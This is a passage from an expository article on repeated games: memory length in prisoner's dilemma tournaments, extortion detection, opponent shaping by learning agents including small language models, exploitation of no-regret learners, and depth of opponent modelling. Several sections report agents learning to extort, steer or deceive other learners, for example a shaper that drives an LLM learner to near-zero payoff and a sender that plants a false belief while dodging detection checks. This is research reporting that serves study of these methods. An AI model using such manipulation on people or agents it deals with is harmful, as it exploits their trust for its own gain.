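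Li and Kendall's practical example, MEM2, switches between tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and constant defection based on the last two rounds. It won a tournament of 19 strategies with 3.045 points a round, against 2.668 for tit-for-tat. They call it a memory-two strategy, but it defects forever once it has chosen constant defection twice, so it also has to remember a choice it may have made many rounds earlier.

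### Memory lengths of the best performers

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times. Each match lasted 200 rounds, but the players did not know this. They had no records of earlier matches or labels identifying their opponents, so they could recognise an opponent only by how it played. The top eleven strategies all came from automated training, in which a program repeatedly varied strategies and kept those that scored best against a large collection of opponents. Below are the top four strategies and two lower-ranked ones with shorter memories, along with the recall that Harper and colleagues list for each.

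| Place | Strategy | Rounds of recall | Score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | Unlimited | 2.955 |
| 2 | Evolved HMM 5 | 5 | 2.954 |
| 3 | Evolved FSM 16 | 16 | 2.952 |
| 4 | PSO Gambler 2_2_2 | Unlimited | 2.938 |
| 10 | PSO Gambler Mem1 | 1 | 2.901 |
| 13 | Winner12 | 2 | 2.849 |

The winning strategy stores only six moves, although its memory is described as "unlimited". It looks up its next move in a table, using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. It therefore has to remember moves from the start of the match, however long ago that was.

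The memory-one strategy in tenth place is the PSO Gambler, which also resists extortioners well. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2019) describes a later tournament of 204 strategies, in which the PSO Gambler came fourth with 2.908 points a round. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won again with 2.944, and tit-for-tat came 69th with 2.638. Choosing four probabilities well thus added 0.27 points a round over tit-for-tat, and the winner's longer memory added less than 0.04 more.

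Harper and colleagues conclude that "first impressions matter", because lookup strategies that used the opening rounds generally did better than those that did not. The evidence for this is weak among strategies with one round of recall. A version of the PSO Gambler that also used the first round scored 0.011 more than the plain version in the 2017 tournament and 0.002 less in the later one.

The trained strategies had an advantage in these tournaments because they had practised against many of the same opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the opponents by drawing a random group from 195 strategies for each of about 45,600 tournaments. Some tournaments had random errors or uncertain match lengths. Trained strategies still took ten of the top fifteen places in standard tournaments, but no strategy did best in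 every type of tournament. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) similarly found that tit-for-tat's success depends on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs.

Glynatsi and colleagues also found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between memory and rank in standard tournaments. When they controlled for other features, using the whole match instead of none of it improved a strategy's position by about 1 percent of the field, or two places out of 195. This probably understates memory's effect, because memory helps a player mainly by changing how it responds, and the controls include how often a strategy cooperates after each outcome. Many long-memory strategies in the collection also use their memory badly.

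Memory seems to be more useful when players make mistakes. With a longer record, a player can tell an accidental defection from a deliberate policy, which it can't do from the last round alone. Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5 percent chance that any move would flip. DBS, a human-designed strategy that analyses its opponent and allows for such errors, won with a score of 2.573 a round and came first in about three-quarters of the repetitions. It did not win when the error rate was 1 percent.

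Even a slightly longer memory can help. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a program that learned a memory-two strategy by being rewarded for both its own payoff and its lead over opponents. The strategy earned more against nearly all the strategies in the study, and adding it to a large population raised the total payoff.

### Recognising copies

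Some trained strategies use their opening moves as a *handshake*, a pattern that lets copies recognise each other. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. Higher-scoring strategies were more likely to reproduce, and each new copy replaced a random player until only one strategy remained.

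Knight and colleagues trained three strategies to take over such populations, and two of them developed handshakes that nobody had designed. One, called TF1, cooperates for two rounds and then defects. If the opponent does the same, TF1 cooperates from then on. Otherwise, it nearly always ends up defecting. When two copies of TF1 meet, defecting in the third round loses each of them 2 of the 600 points it could have earned in a 200-round match. The handshake lets TF1 cooperate with copies of itself while giving almost nothing to other strategies.

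The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, but the best invaders were strategies that researchers had trained simply to earn high scores. These invaders cooperate with many other strategies, so they can do well while they are rare. A handshake is little help to a lone newcomer with no copies to meet, and any player that knows the pattern can imitate it. TF1 limits the damage from imitators by retaliating if its partner defects after the handshake, so it has to keep tracking its partner's moves.

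### Detecting extortion from a record of play

A player can also use its record to check whether an opponent is extorting it. Knight and colleagues' 2019 method starts by counting how often the opponent cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes. In their example, an extortioner with a factor of 2 plays 20 rounds against a player that alternates between cooperation and defection:

| Last round (extortioner, alternator) | True chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Observed in 20 rounds |
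|---|---|---|
| C, C | 8/9 | 2 of 2 |
| C, D | 1/2 | 1 of 5 |
| D, C | 1/3 | 3 of 8 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 of 4 |

The observed rates do not satisfy the exact equations for extortion, so the method finds the closest rule that does. Under an extortionate rule, the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating equals a multiple of its own surplus minus a larger multiple of its opponent's. The observed changes are 0, −0.8, 0.375 and 0. The least-squares fit has multiples of 0.08 and 0.155, and their ratio gives an extortion factor of 1.94. This is close to the true value of 2, even though some of the individual rates are badly wrong. The remaining squared error is 0.04, compared with 1.235 for a player that always cooperates.

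In the tournament of 204 strategies, with 2,000 rounds per match, the same extortioner had an average error of 0.019 and a median estimated factor of 2.005. It won 85 percent of its matches but came 200th by score. The highest scorers had large errors against each other and smaller ones against weak opponents. Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies extort weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones, which they say no memory-one strategy can do.

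The measure alone cannot establish this, because a player's responses to some outcomes may never be observed in a match. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. The memory-one PSO Gambler uses the same four probabilities of cooperating against everyone. If all four can be observed in a match, the strategy's error is about 0.07, so it looks nearly extortionate. If both players cooperate throughout, the method sets the three missing probabilities to 1, and the error is 1.235, the same as for an unconditional cooperator. A fixed rule can therefore look as if it adapts to its opponent. An observer would have to see how the player responds to the same outcomes against different opponents to tell the difference.

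## Steering an opponent that learns

The theorem that extra memory gains nothing does not cover a *learner*, an agent that changes its strategy to raise its own payoff. Even if a learner's strategy depends only on the previous round, earlier matches helped shape it, and the other player's current moves affect which strategy that player will face later.

The earlier results still apply in one respect. If the learner's method of updating never changes, the past can affect its future play only through its current strategy and any data it has gathered since its last update. A player who could see both would need no other record of the past. But the learner's strategy is usually hidden, so the player has to infer it from how the learner has behaved and how that behaviour has changed.

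### Looking one update ahead

Suppose a learner starts by cooperating at random half the time. After each long match, it shifts this rate in the direction that would have raised its own payoff, by 0.2 times the slope of that payoff. The player facing it always defects after the learner defects, and chooses how often to cooperate after the learner cooperates.

| Chance that the player returns cooperation | Player earns before the update | Learner's new rate of cooperation | Player earns after the update |
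|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 2.81 | 45% | 2.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 60% | 2.92 |
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 75% | 3.02 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 90% | 2.89 |

A player who cares only about the current match should never cooperate. One who cares about the match after the learner updates should reciprocate about three-quarters of the learner's cooperation, which lowers the player's payoff now but teaches the learner to cooperate more.

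A patient player can do better still. If it keeps returning half of the learner's cooperation, the learner's cooperation rate climbs towards 100 percent, and the payoffs approach 4 a round for the player and 1.5 for the learner. The player could then defect every time and earn close to 5 a round until the learner learned to stop cooperating. To time this, the player has to know roughly how often the learner cooperates. A player that remembers only the last round can't tell a learner that always cooperates from one that cooperates half of the time and happened to cooperate in that round.

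Choosing one's play for its effect on what the other side will learn is called *opponent shaping*. The best-known early method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Write θ₁ for the numbers that define the player's strategy, θ₂ for the learner's, and V₁ and V₂ for their payoffs. A *naive* learner treats the other side's strategy as fixed and moves uphill on its own payoff, so its step is

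Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

where η is its learning rate. A naive player would climb V₁(θ₁, θ₂) in the same way. A LOLA player instead climbs V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the learner's next step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, a change in the player's strategy now has two effects. It changes the player's payoff directly, and it changes what the learner becomes.

In the table, when a player returns the learner's cooperation half the time, raising that probability changes the player's payoff by −0.96 per unit directly and by +1.74 per unit through the learner's response. The total is +0.78, so a LOLA player returns more cooperation. A naive player would return less because it considers only the direct effect.

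When two LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had seen independently trained agents defect continuously. But LOLA assumes the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, and calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also needs the opponent's payoffs, learning rate and parameters, although *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that a LOLA agent can use a model of the opponent in place of the parameters.

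### Treating a series of matches as one long game

Later methods avoid these calculations by updating the shaper only after a whole series of matches and rewarding it for its total payoff. The learner still updates after every match. If a sacrifice in the first match makes the learner generous enough in the fifth to raise the total, the shaper can learn to make that sacrifice by trial and error, without a formula for the learner's update.

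M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022) combines two agents to steer a learning opponent. An inner agent plays the rounds, and an outer agent chooses the inner agent's strategy for each new match. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, merged the two into a single recurrent network that carries a running summary of play from one round to the next. Their method, Shaper, keeps this summary between matches and erases it only after the whole series. Shaper can therefore use memory of the current match, which the paper calls "history", to retaliate against a defection, and memory across matches, which it calls "context", to see how the opponent has changed.

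They compared Shaper with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd by playing each against naive learners in two games. The Good Shepherd is a shaper that also trains on the whole series but has at most one round of memory. The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma are negative, and two naive learners who defect throughout get −2 each.

| Agent facing a naive learner | Prisoner's dilemma (agent, learner) | Matching pennies (agent, learner) |
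|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Good Shepherd has almost no memory but still gains a point a round over a naive learner, simply because its training rewarded its results over the whole series. That training isn't enough in matching pennies, because the learner can switch to random play between matches, and a fixed rule with one round of memory can't exploit the learner while it is making that switch.

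Khan and colleagues also tested the two kinds of memory separately. In one experiment, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two matches. The shaper should then stop teaching and exploit the learner's fixed strategy. Shaper did so and got −0.8 a round, while an agent without cross-episode memory got −1.25. The paper inconsistently describes this second agent as both Shaper without context and the Good Shepherd. If it was the Good Shepherd, it also lacked most within-episode memory, so the gap can't be attributed to cross-episode memory alone.

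The second experiment, which used matching pennies, is cleaner because it erased Shaper's summary between matches and left everything else the same. When matches lasted only two rounds, erasing the summary cut Shaper's payoff from 0.5 to 0. When they lasted 100 rounds, Shaper earned 0.5 with or without the summary. Memory of earlier matches mattered only in the short matches, apparently because a long match shows enough of the learner's current strategy to make older records unnecessary.

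Shaping can also raise both sides' payoffs. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while Shaper earned 22.44 and the learner it played against earned 21.49. Shaper did this partly by picking up most of the defect coins early on, which left the learner with little but cooperate coins. M-FOS and the Good Shepherd earned about 16 each, far more than the naive learners earned against each other but less than the roughly 24 earned by the learners they shaped.

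Opponent shaping now requires less inside information. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover an update rule, DUOS, that uses only the agent's own payoffs and experience, including the opponent's visible moves. It ranked first on average in tournaments against established shaping methods, some of which had access to their opponents' strategies or parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. This method improved play in controlled environments, but in richer games with hidden roles its results depended heavily on technical settings.

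### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extends the method to language models. Its algorithm, ShapeLLM, uses two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, which play each other in series of five 20-round matches. One copy, the learner, receives a description of the game and the outcome of the last round, and its weights change after every match. The other, the shaper, also receives a running count of the four outcomes in the series, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", and its weights change only after all five matches.

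These counts don't separate one match from another or preserve the order of play, but their sum gives the shaper the number of rounds played so far.

After training, each pair played 100 matches. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of the usual 5. The other payoffs are standard, with 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect and 0 for a lone cooperator. In *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other. Both get 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare.

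| Game | Two learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, every pair of learners settled into a pattern in which one side always swerved, so the average of 2.00 combines unequal payoffs. Which side swerved varied from run to run, but with a shaper it was always the learner. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of learners ended up hunting hare, while the shaper moved its partner to the better outcome for both. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was worth 6 to the shaper. The shaper then taught the learner to cooperate and did so itself, earning 5.88 to the learner's 2.86.

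In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 a round, more than an extortioner could. With these payoffs, an extortioner can earn at most 3.67 a round instead of 13/3. The shaper exceeded that limit because the learner accepted almost nothing, although the learner could have secured 1 a round by defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost zero.

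The learner probably didn't escape because an agent that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so collects little evidence that defecting pays. Something similar happened when Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions in the opposite order. Both models then started out choosing the first action about 99 percent of the time, and in some runs they stuck with it until the researchers added an incentive to explore. With that incentive, the shaper earned 3.99. It also earned at least 3.95 against learners that started out cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. It earned less, 3.50 to the learner's 0.53, when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table.

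### Was it the record or the training?

The shaper had more information than the learner, so Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the information alone was enough. They trained two ordinary learners and gave one of them the outcome counts for the current match.

| Game | Learner with the counts | Learner without |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching pennies | −0.05 | 0.05 |
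| Chicken | 2.60 | 1.38 |
| Chicken, with other action labels for the second learner | 1.00 | 3.00 |

In the first two games, the learner with the richer record gained nothing. In chicken the record seemed to help, as that learner got its preferred outcome in 80 percent of runs. But the models' initial play already favoured it, as it went straight while the other learner swerved in 40 percent of rounds. When the researchers relabelled the second learner's actions, the initial play favoured the second learner instead, and the better-informed one ended up swerving every time. Against an opponent with the same new labels, the ShapeLLM shaper still earned 2.99.

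So seeing more of the current match did not give the learner leverage. Garcia Segura and colleagues conclude that shaping requires an agent to observe and respond to the opponent's learning across matches. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the better-informed learner's record restarted with each match, unlike the shaper's, and its weights also changed after each match, so its training never rewarded it for what the opponent would do later. Either difference could explain the failure. Separating them would require training one agent on the whole series without the counts, and another with counts that carry over between matches but a weight update after every match.

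Khan and colleagues' results suggest that training matters a great deal, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. The Good Shepherd had at most one round of memory, but training on the whole series was enough for it to learn to shape its opponent. If the same holds for language models, a developer who gives an agent a long record but trains it to do well in each match separately shouldn't expect it to shape its opponents.

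Garcia Segura and colleagues tested ShapeLLM on only one model, which has two billion parameters and is small by current standards. They don't know whether larger models would be better at shaping or at resisting it. Each agent could reply only with one of two fixed letters, so it couldn't make promises, threaten or explain itself. The learner adapted through changes to its weights between matches. They did not test an opponent whose weights stay fixed in use, which can adapt only through its context or notes.

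### How much a careful learner can lose

A learner with a mathematical guarantee of low regret is harder to exploit. *Regret* is how much more the learner would have earned by repeating the best single action in every round, against the moves the other side actually made. A *no-regret* learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero in long matches. This is a realistic model of some automated agents. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that most advertisers who bid on the search engine Bing behave roughly like this.

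In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting beats cooperating whatever the other side does, so a no-regret learner soon stops cooperating and nobody can earn more than about 1 a round from it. In matching pennies, nobody can win more than about half of the rounds against it. ShapeLLM's learner fell far short of this standard. It lost almost every round of matching pennies, even though the shaper played heads and tails equally often and always playing heads would have won half of the rounds. The drawback of a no-regret learner is that it also defects against tit-for-tat, because regret is calculated as if the other side would have made the same moves whatever the learner did.

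Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much an *optimiser*, a player who knows it faces a no-regret learner, can gain in general. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimiser could earn in a single round by announcing its action, or its odds over several actions, and letting the learner choose a best response. The optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. It only has to play the same odds in every round, because the learner's play then converges to a best response (*Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, 2025).

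The optimiser can't do better than this if one side's gain is always the other's loss, or if the learner has only two actions. With three actions it sometimes can, if the learner is *mean-based*, which means that it nearly always picks whichever action would have earned the most so far. Many standard learning algorithms are mean-based. Deng and colleagues give an example, with the optimiser's payoff first in each cell:

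| Optimiser plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.01 stands for any very small gain. The Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimiser can earn more by playing Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, Left would have earned the learner 5 points, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner is playing Left. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left's total drops below zero within a few rounds, and the learner moves to Right. Middle now earns the learner 1 point a round, but its total takes the whole second half to return to zero. The learner therefore stays with Right until the end, and the optimiser gets 2 points a round, or about 990 in all.

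The learner loses because its memory is too long. If it had looked at only the last 50 rounds, it would have switched to Middle after about 25 rounds of Bottom, and the optimiser would have lost 2 points in every round after that. A memory that short could fail badly in other matches, though. The optimiser's leverage comes from knowing how the learner learns, and it doesn't need to remember anything about the match except the round number.

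The learner can also protect itself without forgetting. If it reviewed the rounds for each action separately, it would find that Middle would have earned 1 more per round whenever it played Right. A learner that couldn't have gained by replacing one action with another in this way has no *swap regret*, and Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner.

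Braverman and colleagues show what this kind of exploitation looks like in a market. In each round, a buyer values an item at 1/4 with probability 1/2, and at 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. The seller instead gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1, while the buyer keeps a running total for each of the three values:

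- At a value of 1, buying never makes a loss, so the buyer always buys.
- At 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 a round while the item is free and loses 1/2 a round afterwards. The total stays positive until the last round, so it keeps buying too.
- At 1/4, it gains 1/4 a round and then loses 3/4, so it stops after 200 rounds at the high price.

The seller therefore sells in all of the first 200 paid rounds and in half of the remaining 400, which earns it 400. A more elaborate scheme of the same kind can earn it almost the whole value of the item, about 600. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends this result to several buyers.

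The buyer can defend itself here too. At a value of 1/2, it would have done better to stop buying, as it did at 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct a learner that makes this comparison, and the seller can earn no more against it than the best fixed price would bring. Even a buyer that refuses to bid more than the item is worth limits the seller in this example to about 350 under the scheme they describe.

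Facing more than one learner can weaken the optimiser. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than the Stackelberg value. The optimiser can guarantee itself only a different benchmark, which allows for correlation between the learners' actions.

### When mutual extortion leads to cooperation

So far only one side has been shaping the other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, argue that shaping can lead to cooperation when both sides do it. They first train an agent on whole series of matches against naive learners, and it learns to extort them even if it starts out always defecting. When two such extortioners then train against each other, both become cooperative.

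When two extortioners can both still change their strategies, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The earlier result, that two extortioners end up defecting against each other, is about fixed strategies.

The argument depends on having naive learners in the population. In a mixed group, extortion scores higher than constant defection because there are naive learners to extort, and cooperation then scores higher than extortion because other agents are extorting too. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a group of only learning-aware agents, it stayed in mutual defection. Those agents update only after a whole series, so they never see each other learn within a series and have no evidence that their behaviour could change the other side's.

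This also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its opponent as taking naive learning steps from the opponent's current strategy. With few steps, the modeled opponent is still much like the real one, which is also a shaper, and LOLA agents cooperate. If the agents look many steps ahead, the modeled opponent becomes a naive learner, so they learn to extort and do badly against each other. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against a LOLA agent that looked 20 steps ahead, and the agent extorted the learner.

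In a further experiment, Meulemans and colleagues gave both kinds of agent the same type of network but different amounts of memory. The naive learners saw only the current match, while the learning-aware agents saw the whole series. Within a series, the learning-aware agents defected little at first, while the naive learners were becoming more cooperative, and exploited them towards the end. Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other, although nobody told them which kind of opponent they faced. As with ShapeLLM, memory was not the only difference, because the learning-aware agents also trained on the whole series. M-FOS agents with the same network also saw the whole series but ended up defecting. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to an update rule that gives too much weight to the current match.

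A similar pattern appeared in a game where two agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, but split it more evenly among themselves. Even so, the naive learners earned more than they did against agents trained with the older methods.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the division between naive and learning-aware agents. Their agents played half of their 100-round matches against each other and half against random memory-one strategies, again without knowing whom they faced. To do well against such varied opponents, an agent has to work out its opponent's strategy during the match and adapt to it. The agent learns *in context*, from what it has seen so far, while its weights stay the same.

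An agent that adapts in this way can be extorted, just as a naive learner can. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative, within matches and over training. In the full mixture, agents went through all of these stages without any special mechanism and ended up cooperating.

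Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, agents trained only against each other, so they had no reason to learn how to adapt. In the other, they still met varied opponents, but were told before each match what strategy the opponent used or whether it was another learning agent. An agent with this information doesn't need to learn about its opponent during the match, so the other side can't influence it by shaping what it learns, and both end up worse off.

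Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against a similar mix of opponents, with 40 percent of the weight on copies of itself, 40 percent on naive learners and the rest on opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In self-play, DUOS had the highest average score of the tournament entrants.

Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large language models, since these also learn in context and train on very varied material. Their agents, however, were small recurrent networks that played only the prisoner's dilemma. The result was also fragile under one of their two training methods, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Pairs of extortioners trained this way first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

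## Modelling the other agent's reasoning, and why commitment can beat it

The learners that shapers exploit treat the other player as part of the environment. A player can instead reason about what the other player is thinking, including what that player thinks about them. This takes more than a record of the match, because two players with identical records can draw different conclusions.

Suppose Ann and Ben have played rock-paper-scissors many times. Both have mostly played paper, and both remember every round. Ann's next move depends on her modelling depth:

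| Ann's depth | What she expects Ben to play, and why | Ann plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paper, because he has mostly played it | Scissors |
| 1 | Scissors, because he expects paper from her | Rock |
| 2 | Rock, because he expects her to play scissors against his paper | Paper |
| 3 | Paper, because he expects her to play rock | Scissors |

With more recall, Ann could count Ben's moves more accurately, but she could not choose a row from the count alone. She also has to check which row has predicted Ben's moves correctly so far. At depth 3 she plays scissors again, so her move does not show whether she has worked through three levels or none.

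### What each level earns

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated players like Ann to measure the value of each extra level. Each player makes a prediction at every level it can reach, and relies more on a level whose recent predictions were correct. Each match lasted 20 rounds.

Depth-1 players clearly beat depth-0 players, and won almost every round when both sides updated their beliefs quickly. Depth-2 players beat depth-1 players by nearly as much. Depth-3 players beat depth-2 players only narrowly, and depth-4 players had no advantage over depth-3 players. At that point, the player who updated beliefs faster usually won.

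The gains also ran out in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, and in a bidding game where each player has five tokens and can use each only once, so having only three moves does not seem to explain the limit. De Weerd and colleagues trace it to the depth-2 opponent. When none of its predictions work against a depth-3 player, this opponent falls back on simpler play until they start working again, and the constant switching makes it hard to predict. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) found a similar limit in a repeated game of trust between an investor and a trustee. A trustee who reasons one level deeper than the investor exploits the investor, and an investor who reasons one level deeper than the trustee sees through this and invests less, but behaviour hardly changes from level 4 onwards.

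Memory also affected how easily the shallower player could be exploited. In de Weerd and colleagues' model, a player who updates quickly also forgets older rounds quickly. Such opponents were the easiest for deeper players to exploit, because they reacted to the latest move with great confidence. Opponents who gave more weight to older rounds were harder to predict, although those who never updated at all lost nearly every round. Additional experiments suggested that in simple games like rock-paper-scissors, an agent gains more from remembering what its opponent did than from modelling what it thinks. In the bidding game, however, modelling had benefits that memory could not provide.

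### Deceiving a shallower opponent

A deeper player can also plant a false belief. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a game in which a sender proposes how to split one unit of money in each of 12 rounds. The receiver can accept or reject each proposal, and if it rejects, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at depth 0 and believes there are two kinds of sender. A haggler starts with an offer near zero and raises it after a rejection, so the receiver benefits from rejecting its low offers. A random sender picks its offers blindly, so rejecting them achieves nothing and the receiver should accept any offer.

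A depth-1 sender can work out how the receiver will reason. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a haggler would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make low offers as high ones, so the receiver doesn't change its mind and keeps accepting. The sender ends up with 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects it to keep. The receiver remembers every offer, but it doesn't consider the true explanation.

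It can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues add two checks:

- Are the offers as varied as a sender of the supposed kind would make them? A file-compression program tests this, since a string of near-identical offers compresses too well.
- Has the receiver earned about as much as it should have by now?

The receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the match if no kind of sender it knows passes both checks. The deeper sender can foresee this, so it has to vary its offers and leave the receiver a plausible total, which narrows the gap between them. A sender that gains only if it keeps more than half of the money declines to deal under most settings of the checks.

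The record of the match does protect the shallower player here, because both checks rely on it. But with strict settings, the receiver also cuts off senders that really are random, and earns less from them.

Agents that model others more deeply can naturally become suspicious of them, and this suspicion can hurt the agents themselves. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates buyers who disguise their preferences from a seller, and sellers who learn to reinterpret or ignore what the buyers' choices seem to reveal. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents suspect honest partners of trickery and do worse as a result.

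Language models show something similar. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which of several rooms is fatal. In the 79 runs where this agent acted honestly, 44 percent of the agents who voiced scepticism about its warnings entered the fatal room, compared with 21 percent of those who did not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75 and 10 percent. These are correlations, so something else may have caused both the doubts and the bad choices.

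### How deeply language models reason

A player's move reveals its depth of reasoning only if each depth leads to a different move, and in many familiar games some depths lead to the same move. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of items, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. The best reply to any claim is to claim everything else, so a player who reasons two steps from a starting claim makes that same claim.

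*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice. In one, two players each pick a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player who picks exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24 points, and exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A player who doesn't think about the other player picks 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, reaching 50 after ten steps.

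Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B in four such games that called for one to ten steps of reasoning. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the models generally went one step further, as they should. Their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, not from replying badly at any one step. Zhang and Sarkar also cite a 2024 replication of some older guessing games, in which reasoning-trained models took about three steps and people took fewer than two.

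In a second condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Accuracy fell sharply, and by more in some games than in others. These models could reason deeply about an opponent once they knew its level, but struggled to infer that level from a record of its moves. A developer who just gives such an agent a longer record may therefore gain little. Models did substantially better when their written reasoning explicitly considered how the opponent was thinking.

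Against simple opponents, models can use a record of past moves very well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule based on recent moves 90 percent of the time, and others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them. The strongest models won more often than people did, and against more complex programs. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues searched for short programs that predict each player's moves. The best predictor for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best predictor for people.

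That model dates from 2025, so current ones are probably better still. But none of the 15 opponents reasoned about how the player was modelling them, so winning required skill at finding patterns and at most one level of reasoning about the opponent.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that a language model chooses its reasoning level based on the type of game it recognises and keeps to that level throughout a repeated game. If that is right, an opponent who identified the level early could stay one level above it for the rest of the game.

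### Extortion as an ultimatum

A deeper model of the opponent can also be a disadvantage. Press and Dyson show this with an extortioner who faces an opponent with a theory of mind. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The extortioner's rule ties the two payoffs together, so if the rule never changes, the opponent earns the most by cooperating fully.
2. An opponent with a theory of mind realises that the extortioner chose this rule and could choose another.
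3. Refusing to cooperate hurts both players, which gives the extortioner a reason to offer better terms.
4. The opponent therefore faces an ultimatum. It can accept a small share, or refuse at its own expense and hope for a larger one.
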